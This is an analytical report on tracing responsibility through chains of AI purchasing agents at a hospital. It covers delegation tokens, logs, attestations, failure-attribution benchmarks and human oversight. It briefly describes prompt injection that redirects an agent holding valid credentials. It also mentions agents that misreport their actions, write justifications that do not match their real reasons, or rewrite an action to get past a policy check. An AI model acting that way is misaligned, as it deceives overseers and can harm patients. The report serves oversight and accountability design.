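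Expiry times limit the damage only if the servers set them carefully. If every new token lasts an hour and each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, three exchanges can extend a one-hour permission to almost four hours. The server can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it came from. For actions that are hard to undo, it can also issue tokens that last only a few minutes, though a long task will then need frequent renewals.

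A recipient can ask the issuer whether a token is still valid before each important action. Otsuka and colleagues describe a faster method, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, in which the issuer immediately alerts every subscribed service. For the heparin order, the wholesaler would have to subscribe to the hospital's alerts and pass them on to the warehouse company. If either company didn't take part, the warehouse agent could continue with the order after the hospital withdrew permission.

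The hospital can keep its own agents' real credentials in a vault. Each agent holds only a reference to them, and the vault either makes the call itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call. Staff can cut off an agent by cancelling its reference. This gives the hospital good control over the purchasing agent and its subagents, but not over the tokens that other companies issue.

Cancelling a token doesn't bring back boxes that have already left the warehouse. The dispatch program may release the boxes seconds after it receives the request, so a short delay before dispatch could help more than a faster way to withdraw permission. The contract could also require the warehouse to check for cancellations just before the boxes leave.

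### Whether anyone can prove authorisation at the fourth hop

In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues judged that no deployed protocol could cryptographically prove which person had authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hop. In the heparin order, the third hop is the subagent's request to the wholesaler, and the fourth is the wholesaler's request to the warehouse, where the substitution happened. Someone investigating the substitution would therefore lack cryptographic proof of who had authorised these two requests.

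The judgement still seems right for chains that cross several companies. IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) specifies a method for carrying a person's identity between organisations. It was open for final comments until 11 May, and the IETF lists implementations from Okta, Auth0, Ping Identity and Keycloak. But Liu and colleagues point out that the method does not record each step of the delegation.

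Commercial products are also adopting parts of the solution. Cyber Jack (2026), in *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents*, reports that FusionAuth, a login product, has added token exchange for agents, which makes the `act` claim easier to use but doesn't remove its weaknesses. Vouched's *Why OAuth isn’t enough* advertises a product with delegation chains, limits on each agent's permissions, and withdrawal of permissions that cascades down the chain. This product is the most direct challenge to the April judgement. Even if it works as advertised, it would help the hospital only if the wholesaler and the warehouse company could also check the product's credentials.

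The standards remain unsettled. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco were still discussing what a service needs to know about the subagent that contacts it. Flanagan argues that the answer depends on the purpose, because a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it. That would protect the pharmacist's privacy but make it harder to find out later whose permission the agent used.

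Otsuka and colleagues believe that more engineering alone won't close the gap, which seems too pessimistic for proof of authorisation. The drafts already describe how agents could sign each handover and how a recipient could check the limits, so the main obstacle is getting many companies to adopt the same method. The hospital may not need cryptographic proof for every order. A contract and ordinary business records may be enough for paper towels, but the hospital could reasonably refuse to buy newborns' heparin from any supplier that can't show who authorised a change.

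### Valid tokens for the wrong order

Even if every company in the heparin order had adopted the best of these proposals, the newborn unit would still have received the stronger vials. Every signature would have been genuine, because the pharmacist did authorise the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent did start the subagent, and the wholesaler did allow the warehouse agent to substitute products.

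Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents under attack. Someone can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them instead of its principal's wishes. The agent still holds a valid token issued to it, so every check of its identity and permission succeeds. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that cryptography can ever prove what an agent intends. The heparin order shows that the same thing can happen without an attacker if the agents miss a reason.

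A permission helps to meet the tracking condition but is not enough, because it only limits what an agent may do, and tracking also concerns how the agent chooses within those limits. The hospital can turn some reasons into limits. If it authorises only weak heparin, a service that enforces this will refuse the strong vials even if it has no information about newborns. But somebody has to think of each limit in advance, and this one would not stop an order for weak vials in confusing new packaging.

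Very narrow permissions can also prevent an agent from responding well to an unexpected problem. An agent that is only allowed to buy one product from one wholesaler can't borrow heparin from a nearby hospital when stocks run out. That restriction may be right for a dangerous drug if the agent can reach the duty pharmacist quickly.

The token provides even less evidence for the tracing condition. Its `sub` claim names the pharmacist, which an investigator might mistake for evidence that the pharmacist approved the order and understood how the chain would handle it. Liu and colleagues allow a server to skip the consent step when a standing authorisation already covers the handover. The hospital's IT department could have set up such an authorisation years earlier, and every token would still name the pharmacist, who might never have heard of the warehouse company.

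## Keeping records that show which agent did what

An access token can show that the purchasing agent had permission to order heparin, but not what the agent asked for. To find out how the wrong vials or tubing reached a ward, an investigator needs a log of what each agent received, did and returned. The log should let an outsider, such as a regulator, reconstruct the events without relying on the people who built the chain.

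### What to record at each hop

Whatever the law requires, each company should log every handover and tool call, with at least these items:

- The caller and the callee, down to the particular running copy of each agent.
- The task text as the caller sent it and as the callee received it.
- The permission the callee used, including its limits.
- The callee's model and version, and the version of its instructions.
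- The times at which the work started and ended.
- The result, including any errors, refusals and retries.
- An identifier that stays the same along the whole chain, and the number of each earlier step that this step relied on.

Software between two agents may shorten or reformat a message, so the text received can differ from the text sent. If the subagent sends "no substitutes" and the sales agent receives only a product code, the fault lies in the software that connects them.

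Logs need to include retries because the final action may not show what the agent tried first. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the policy or found a way around it.

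The same paper distinguishes recording that an action happened from recording enough to reconstruct it. A log might list every call to the price tool but omit the search terms. One missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If no entry records what the tubing is made of, nobody can tell from the log whether the chain obeyed the "no latex" rule.

The software that runs an agent should write the log, since agents sometimes misreport what they did. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that this software also sign a digital fingerprint of each output. The signature proves exactly what text the company's system released, though not that the text was harmless. If the hospital signs its log only after an incident, the signature can't rule out that somebody edited the log before then.

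### The log lines in which "latex-free" disappears

A shortened log of the tubing order might look like this, without the permissions, models and received texts:

```text
order=TUB-0412 step=1 relies_on=none time=10:02:05
  from=officer to=orchestrator
  task="Reorder 4,000 latex-free infusion tubes for pump P40,
        approved supplier, at most 20,000 euros"

order=TUB-0412 step=2 relies_on=1 time=10:02:11
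  from=orchestrator to=subagent
  task="Compare offers for latex-free tubing, pump P40, 4,000 units"

order=TUB-0412 step=3 relies_on=2 time=10:02:19
  from=subagent to=price_tool
  item="infusion tubing" fits_pump="P40" quantity=4000
  result="14 offers, cheapest T-220 at 18,400 euros"

order=TUB-0412 step=4 relies_on=2,3 time=10:02:26
  from=subagent to=orchestrator
  result="Cheapest compatible tubing: T-220, 18,400 euros"

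order=TUB-0412 step=5 relies_on=1,4 time=10:02:31
  from=orchestrator to=sales_agent
  task="Supply 4,000 of T-220, charge hospital account"
```

"Latex-free" appears in steps 1 and 2 but not in step 3, because the price tool has no field for material. In step 4 the subagent reports only "compatible", and step 5 contains only a product code.

If the hospital had kept the results but not the tasks, an investigator would see the word "compatible" but couldn't tell whether the subagent had ignored the requirement or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps by asking a model to find the agent and the step at fault in 220 failed runs from three agent systems. With full logs, the model named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30%. With only the agents' outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

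### Measuring how much of the chain the records recover

*Auditable Agents* defines two measures of how well records link actions to the people behind them. For each action, an investigator starts with the agent or program that carried it out and works back towards the person who made the original request, stopping at the first gap in the records.

attribution completeness = actions whose full chain the investigator recovers ÷ all relevant actions

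attribution chain depth = total number of parties recovered, over all actions ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose the heparin order involved ten relevant actions, and the wholesaler's log names the hospital's account but not the agent that sent the request.

| Action | Number of actions | Parties in the full chain | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent reads the stock level and starts the subagent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
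| Subagent runs three searches and sends the request | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sales agent checks the account and contacts the warehouse | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Warehouse agent substitutes stronger vials | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Dispatch program releases the boxes | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The investigator recovers the full chain for six of the ten actions, so attribution completeness is 60%. Across all ten actions, the investigator recovers 23 parties, so the average depth is 2.3. That average is of little use until the hospital compares it with the true average of 3.5, because a system with longer chains could score higher than 2.3 and still fail to show who asked for what.

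The 60% also makes the records look more useful than they are, because the six recovered actions are routine and don't include the substitution. The hospital should therefore calculate completeness separately for actions that could cause serious harm. In this example, one extra field in the wholesaler's log, naming the subagent, would let the investigator continue in the hospital's own log and would raise completeness to 100%.

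Calculating either measure requires already knowing the true chain, so the hospital can do it for a test order but not for an order whose origin is unknown. *Auditable Agents* doesn't report either measure for a working system, but it does report the delay added by software that checks and logs each tool call before the call runs. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, which is tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. However, that software recorded only the immediate actor and the session, not the whole chain of delegation.

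The paper also describes a way to recover some information when logs are missing. The agents' models add a faint statistical signal to their choice of words, and someone with the right key can use it to identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the word fragments correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it still achieved 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The researchers built these tools themselves. The signal must also be in the text from the start, so the hospital could not apply the method to messages it has already received from a supplier.

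### Why records stop at a company's edge

The hospital can order its own staff to keep good logs, but it has to negotiate for the wholesaler's logs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* gives several reasons why a company might refuse to share its logs. Its intermediate work may contain trade secrets, or personal data protected by privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR. It may not want customers to know who its suppliers are, and it may use a different monitoring protocol. The hospital has no contract with the warehouse company, so it may have no right to ask for that company's records.

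Information also gets lost unintentionally. *Auditable Agents* notes that people and programs often copy an agent's output into emails, reports and ticketing systems, which removes the identifiers that linked it to the chain. Combining several companies' partial logs into one reliable account remains an open problem.

The hospital also has secrets to protect, because its task texts may reveal facts about patients. It could keep the full texts itself and give the wholesaler only their fingerprints. In a dispute, it could show the relevant texts to an investigator, who could use the fingerprints to check whether anyone had changed them.

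### Signed reports about the next company

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes to bridge the gap with attestations, which are signed statements about work someone did. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, B monitors C and sends A a signed summary of C's performance. The paper's sample report records that a subtask is complete, along with its quality score of 0.87 and the computing time it used. In the heparin order, the wholesaler would monitor the warehouse company and report to the hospital. The hospital would monitor only how well the wholesaler does that monitoring.

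The signature proves that the wholesaler made the statement. The hospital must still trust that the warehouse company gave the wholesaler accurate information, that the wholesaler examined it competently, and that the wholesaler would report bad news even if doing so risked losing a customer. The paper suggests that an independent body certify the wholesaler's monitoring. This would help, but the certifier would probably have inspected the wholesaler's general procedures, not this order.

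An attestation can also be true but useless. "Order completed, quality 0.98" would accurately describe the heparin delivery, because the wholesaler's policy allowed the substitution, but it doesn't mention that a substitution took place. The hospital should specify what the report must cover, including which product and strength left the warehouse, whether they matched the order, and who or what approved any change.

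Staff can easily expose a false report of this kind by comparing it with the labels on the boxes. Claims about what happened inside the warehouse are harder to check. The contract could require each attestation to include a fingerprint of the underlying records and let the hospital inspect a random sample of those records. The wholesaler then couldn't rewrite a record later without changing its fingerprint. As with test runs, if 5% of reports were false, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But sampling would probably miss a single false report about newborns' heparin, so the hospital should check every report about it.

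To detect empty reports, the hospital could arrange with the wholesaler's management to place test orders with a known problem, such as an out-of-stock product. If the report on such an order looks the same as all the others, the wholesaler isn't really monitoring anything.

Two other techniques reduce the need to trust summaries. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* proposes that each company sign its agents' outputs and attach evidence that the previous company authorised the handover. An investigator could then verify the path of delegation and the exact outputs, but would have to judge the outputs' quality separately. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. The warehouse company might use one to show that its software had matched every product code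 to an order while keeping its other customers' orders secret. The proof couldn't show whether a worker had put the right vials in the box.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Even complete logs take a long time to read. For the Who&When benchmark, three experts spent a total of 84 hours examining 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems to identify which agent caused each failure and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used their verdicts to test whether language models could do this work, which it calls automated failure attribution.

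They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success:

decisive step = the smallest t such that the run failed, but would have succeeded with a correct action at step t

Of the methods tested, giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent and was right 53.5% of the time. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step and was right 14.2% of the time.

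Results improved considerably in 2026, when *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the responsible step in 52.7%. The method first links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It then marks steps that may have broken a requirement, follows their effects through the run, and considers whether correcting each one would have saved the task. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked one of them, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent's reading of the table as the error, rather than the retrieval or the final answer.

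| Failures tested | Researchers | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, 58 runs of a hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| 220 natural failures with full logs | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs with inserted errors | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

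The third row comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). They also tested the other 126 runs in Who&When, which came from automatically generated systems, and found the right step in 50.0% of them. Those runs had at most ten steps, while runs of the hand-built system had up to 130. A busy purchasing chain may be closer to the longer runs, so the lower figure in the third row is probably the better guide for the hospital. The method in the fourth row used the correct answer to each task and could re-run the system to check suspected errors, which a hospital can't always do.

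### Why scores on inserted errors are too optimistic

The highest scores come from Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset was built by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping those in which the error caused a failure. The error responsible for each failure is therefore known, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

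In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with inserted errors, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. Part of the drop may be due to training data, since the program learned from 6,257 runs with inserted errors and only 218 natural failures.

But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors also leave clues. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. It read each step's reasoning in isolation, so it must have recognised something in the wording. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time.

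On a different benchmark, a similar classifier correctly attributed 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural failures. GPT-4.1, with no special training, correctly attributed 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. A hospital choosing an attribution product should therefore ask how the product performs on natural failures.

On current evidence, these methods are useful for deciding where to look first. Deng and colleagues' method picked a step within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of Who&When failures. The methods can also be more informative about many failures than about one. Zhang and colleagues found that even their early methods correctly identified which of four agents caused the most failures overall. The hospital could use such a result to choose which agent to repair, but it shouldn't accept the method's result for a single overdose without checking the log.

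### When a failure has several causes

Sometimes there is no single right answer, because people can blame different agents for the same logged events depending on which rule they use. In the tubing order, a warning from the subagent or a question from the orchestrator would probably have prevented the mistake. Who&When's rule selects the subagent because it acted first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, an early mistake is not decisive if a later agent has the explicit job of catching it. If the hospital had told the orchestrator to check the subagent's work, this rule would select the orchestrator.

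The opposite problem arises when two faults are each enough to cause the failure, such as a missing ban on substitutes and an order form with no field for such a ban. Correcting either fault alone would not prevent the failure, so a test that corrects one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither was a cause.

Experts disagree about such cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper argues that benchmarks with one official answer understate what language models can do, since a model may get no credit for a reasonable alternative. It recommends asking several models, several times each, and collecting the different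 explanations. A list of possible causes with the evidence for each is more useful to an investigator than one name, and more honest if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

These methods are also limited to the agents and steps in the log. They cannot identify the hospital manager who bought a price tool without a material filter, because the manager took no step in the run.

### When agents' explanations are wrong

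A log may include an agent's explanation of its choice, such as "T-220 was the cheapest compatible product". This shows what the agent wrote, but not necessarily why it chose the product. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match its internal state. The subagent might have chosen T-220 because it was first on the list, and then written a sensible justification.

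Wrong explanations from agents could mislead automated investigators in particular, because they rely heavily on what agents write about their choices. When Xu and Gao removed the agents' written reasoning from one set of runs, the accuracy of three leading models fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. An agent that gives a plausible but wrong account of its choices might therefore shift suspicion to another agent.

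The hospital should keep these explanations in the log but label them as the agent's own account. It can check an explanation by repeating the search in a copy of the chain with the offers reordered. If the subagent now picks whichever product comes first, price was not the real reason.

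## Naming a person who understands the chain and can stop it

Good records help an investigator after a harm, but the tracing condition has to hold beforehand, while somebody can still prevent one. To check it, the hospital can go through the people connected with the tubing order and ask about each of them:

- Can this person understand what the chain may do?
- Does this person see that others may hold them to account for it?
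- Can this person intervene?

The 2018 statement of the condition covers only understanding and accountability. The ability to intervene is a practical addition, but it fits the theory's purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people along the chain who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes, and someone who understands the chain and expects the blame still can't prevent them without a means of stopping it.

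| Person | Understands what the chain may do? | Expects to answer for it? | Can intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's purchasing officer | Partly; knows why latex matters, but not that the price tool ignores material | Yes | Barely; the order went out 26 seconds after the request |
| Hospital's IT lead | Could; has access to the logs, the instructions and the tool's list of inputs | Perhaps not; may see purchases as another department's business | Yes, inside the hospital |
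| Engineer at the AI provider | Knows the model's general weaknesses, but not this chain | For faults in the model, but probably not for tubing | Can change the model, but not stop one order |
| Sales manager at the supplier | Knows the supplier's agents, but not the latex requirement | For delivering what the hospital ordered | Yes, until the goods leave |
| Dispatcher at the carrier | Knows only the collection and delivery | For late or damaged deliveries | Can hold the van |

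Nobody gets a clear yes in every column. The IT lead comes closest, because the condition requires only that a person be "in the position to understand" the system. Almost anyone could understand the chain after a year of study, so the phrase should mean that the IT lead could understand it with the time, training and access the job actually provides.

The IT lead may not expect to answer for a patient's allergic reaction. The hospital could add this to the job description, but that doesn't guarantee that the IT lead will take the duty seriously or know which orders are dangerous. Spending an afternoon on the ward with the purchasing officer might help more with both.

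### When knowledge and accountability belong to different people

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have too little training with the weapon and overestimate what it can do. Even if everyone means well, no one meets the tracing condition, because no one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

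The heparin order shows the same split. The wholesaler's software staff know the warehouse agent may send another strength when a product runs out, but they assume a hospital will tell them if a substitute would be dangerous. The pharmacist feels responsible for the newborns but assumes the hospital can only receive weak heparin if it orders weak heparin.

Delegation across firms makes the split harder to fix. The military can send its commanders on a course about the weapon because it knows which weapon they will use. The pharmacist may not know that the warehouse company exists, and the warehouse staff may not know that they supply a newborn unit, so neither has a reason to contact the other. Each additional company adds more people who know about a limit that the pharmacist doesn't.

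The hospital could ask each supplier for a list of the ways its agents may depart from an order, then give the lists to the person who answers for the chain. The wholesaler's entry could be as short as "may substitute another strength," which would not reveal how its software works.

### Whether a team could meet the condition together

The 2018 text is unclear about whether one person must have both kinds of understanding or a group can share them. It first refers to understanding "on the part of one or more relevant human persons", which seems to allow a group, but then explains this as "at least one human agent" who has both kinds.

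There is a good case for allowing teams. No single person understands every part of an airliner, and a pilot may rely on other people's inspections. Requiring one person to understand everything would rule out most complex technology, including technology that people control fairly well. A team can also cover nights and holidays, and can continue when a member resigns.

One argument against letting a group meet the condition is that the programmers and commanders together know the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. If combining their knowledge were enough, calling them a team would close the responsibility gap without changing anything about the weapon or the people. Another argument is that an institution can't feel the prospect of blame in the way that makes a person check an order twice. It can pay compensation and discipline staff, but a person still has to notice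 the danger and act.

The objection applies only to a team whose members never combine their knowledge. Several people can hold the detailed expertise as long as at least one of them has an overview, knows whom to ask, and expects to answer for the result. The IT lead could fill this role by consulting the pharmacist about drugs and the purchasing staff about contracts. The wholesaler's engineers can belong to such a team only if the contract requires them to answer the IT lead's questions.

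### When nobody could have foreseen the particular failure

The purchasing officer might object that nobody could have known which subagents the orchestrator would start, let alone that one of them would write "compatible". The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised a general version of this problem in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). He pointed out that tracing someone's responsibility back to an earlier choice seems to require that the person could have foreseen the outcome when making that choice. In many cases where people want to assign blame, the person could not have foreseen it.

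One of Vargas's examples is Jeff, who at fifteen makes himself rude because he thinks it will attract girls. It works, and the rudeness becomes part of his character. Decades later, as a manager, he cruelly lays off long-serving employees without a second thought. Most people would blame him. But if he is by then too insensitive to act otherwise, the blame must trace back to his teenage decision, and no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise the requirement of foresight, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

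John Martin Fischer, whose work with Ravizza underlies the tracing condition, replied with Tognazzini in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009). They argue that the answer depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Jeff couldn't have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day, or perhaps that he would fire anyone. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough.

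Fischer and Tognazzini also reply to a case in which a mother on her first trip to Florida freezes in fear as an alligator approaches her son. They doubt that she is responsible for failing to save him, but if she is, they would trace her responsibility to her failure to find out about the local wildlife. Another reply concerns a man who throws his young niece into the air after a few beers and drops her. He could have foreseen the risk of dropping her, even though he couldn't have foreseen that he actually would.

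The officer's case also allows narrower and broader descriptions:

1. A subagent started at 10:02:11 reports T-220 as "compatible", and tubing that contains latex arrives.
2. An agent somewhere in the chain loses a safety requirement.
3. Something goes wrong with an order.

The officer couldn't have foreseen the exact sequence of events, and on Fischer and Tognazzini's view didn't need to. But anyone can foresee that something might go wrong with a technology, so if that were enough, everyone who used an agent would be responsible for everything it did. A reasonable standard is that the foreseeable problem should be specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, knowing that agents sometimes lose safety requirements gives the officer a reason to compare the final order with the original request.

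Whether the officer should have known this depends on what the hospital told its staff. The IT lead had a greater duty to inquire because they could have tested the chain. If the officer asked whether the agents reliably keep every requirement and the IT lead said yes without testing them, responsibility traces to the IT lead.

*More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) accepts that the reply may work for Jeff, who decided to become a certain kind of person, but not for people who change gradually with no decisive moment. Chains of agents can grow in the same way. A hospital might first let an agent compare prices, then place small orders, then deal with a supplier's agent, and finally start subagents. Each step looks like a minor extension of the last, and nobody decides to run a chain of five systems. Shabo suggests that people may sometimes be blameworthy for the cumulative effect of their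 choices even if they could not have foreseen it at any particular time.

The hospital could avoid depending on that suggestion by requiring the IT lead to approve the whole map again whenever someone adds an agent or a permission, and at least twice a year. An IT lead who approved the map without reading it would then have made an identifiable choice with foreseeable risks.

Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. Matt King, for example, argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains responsibility in the cases it is meant to explain, according to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016). That view might simplify the question of blame, but someone would still need to understand the chain before it runs.

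### Whether people who accept responsibility also pay attention

Tesla drivers are a useful comparison, because the company tells them to supervise the car and makes them agree to remain responsible for it. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff et al., 2025) draws on 103 existing interviews with users of Autopilot and the more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta. After excluding four interviews in German, it searches the rest for evidence about tracking and tracing. For tracing, the criteria were whether drivers knew that they must stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel, were ready to take over, and accepted responsibility.

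Nineteen drivers explicitly agreed that they must keep control and responsibility, and one expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. Their behaviour was less consistent. Thirty-nine said they drove with both hands on the wheel and thirteen with one, and some put just enough weight on it for the car's sensor to detect. Several paid less attention on familiar motorways. Drivers tended to be more relaxed with Autopilot than with the Beta system, which they trusted less.

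The interviewees came mainly from online groups for Tesla owners, so they probably knew more about the cars than most drivers. The standard for knowledge was also rather low. A driver could meet it by knowing Tesla's instructions, while the tracing condition requires understanding what the car can do. The hospital could make the same mistake by training its staff to "always review the agent's orders" without telling them that the price tool can't search by material.

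Experience can also make people less inclined to check. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study in which 56 people, mostly computing students, judged an AI system's answers about seven videos. After each answer, participants said whether they would reject the system's help with a similar task, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully. They chose verification in 58.7% of cases, but the odds of choosing a more trusting option rose by about 22% with each task. These were stated intentions over a short session, so they only hint at what an officer might do after a year of correct deliveries.

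Reliable automation can weaken the supervision meant to catch its failures. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research in which more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Managers use the term "span of control" for the number of subordinates one person can direct. The few figures available for AI agents are small. In the *ParallelPilot* (2026) user study, people ran an average of 3.25 programming agents at once with a monitoring tool, and about one fewer without it. They finished more work with the tool, but their sense of control rose only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four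 sessions in parallel, but returns to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

These figures show how many agents people chose to run, not how many they could supervise safely. Most participants in the ParallelPilot study also had little experience running agents in parallel, so practice might raise the number. But an orchestrator that starts dozens of agents would still far exceed the capacity of a person who can follow four.

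A chain's speed also limits supervision. At 26 seconds an order, one chain running without a break could place 138 orders an hour. If the officer needs two minutes to check an order properly, he or she can check 30 an hour. The hospital would have to slow the chain down, hire four more officers, or decide which orders a person needs to check.

Agents could also monitor other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that the monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that noticing a problem doesn't by itself prevent it. The hospital can still use automatic monitors to choose which orders the officer sees, as long as it tests how many bad orders they miss.

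### Approval fatigue

Many systems ask a person to approve each action, on the assumption that the person will reject the bad ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with deliberately dangerous commands gives better evidence. The website Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used its comparison to justify replacing manual approval as the default. However, the decline within a session fits what people in other studies describe.

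If the officer did no better, the approval step would add very little. At four wrong orders a year and a 5% catch rate, it would stop one every five years. Purchase orders may be easier to judge than computer commands, so the hospital should measure the officer's catch rate by slipping known mistakes into the queue.

User review also fails for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 cases users had let agents act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. A busy user can approve a one-line command without realising that it runs a script that deletes files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that software workers may keep approving actions because of delivery pressure, and that agents sometimes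 do more than the user asked while staying within their permissions.

A person who switches off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data in which experienced users more often approved actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of answering every request.

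Approving a whole plan also reduces the number of requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans and infers that they read plans carefully, although plans may need changes more often than single commands do. But approving the plan would not have prevented the mistake in the tubing order. The plan would have been to compare offers for latex-free tubing and order the cheapest, which the officer would rightly have approved, and the mistake would have happened afterwards. One well-designed check of the actual product, just before the order goes out, would protect patients better than approving the plan or every search.

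### When the named person only absorbs the blame

Naming an overseer can make matters worse if the person has little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a nearby human takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

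Current management advice could encourage this. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) discusses recommendations from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that organisations name an accountable human for every decision and govern the whole system, including its developers. Both recommendations are sensible, but naming a person is much easier than governing several companies, so a hospital might do only the first.

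In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems at work. The doctors made the final decisions themselves and treated the AI as an assistant. In the management group, the system's output became the default, and workers had to justify departing from it.

The bank workers had the least control over decisions they had to defend. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the workers explained the results to customers. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One loan officer saw two friends in very similar situations get opposite answers and could only tell the customer, "I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers thought the system had failed to consider that some bankruptcies were caused by medical costs or natural disasters. They had few ways to add this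 information or change the decision.

Lee and colleagues call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to an AI system. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. Each arrangement also came from a different kind of work, which may explain some of the differences between them. But the interviews do show how a person can accept accountability without the understanding or power to exercise it well.

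The purchasing officer may become the person officially expected to explain the tubing order without being able to explain it. When a nurse asks why the tubing contains latex, the officer can only say that the system chose it. To do better, the officer would need to be able to read the log, add a requirement that can't be expressed in the price tool, and cancel the order. If the hospital won't make this possible, it should not name the officer as the overseer.

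### Making sure that the person can stop the chain

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a "human in the loop" is no real control if that person gets the wrong evidence or arrives too late. The overseer needs clear authority, a checkpoint suited to the risk, and a basis for judgment that doesn't come only from the agent, and their decision must be able to stop the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking a person about an irreversible action after it has happened only notifies them and gives them no control over it.

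Jarmak similarly distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that prevents the next step. If the officer clicks "reject" but the orchestrator can still contact the supplier, the hospital can still receive the latex tubing. The ordering system should send nothing until it receives an approval, and it should treat a missing answer as a rejection.

Stopping the orchestrator may leave its subagents running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal on to its subagents, that every agent have a time limit in case the signal doesn't reach it, and that the platform cap the number of subagents and the resources they use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and attempts to reverse an agent's actions may not work when agents act quickly and irreversibly.

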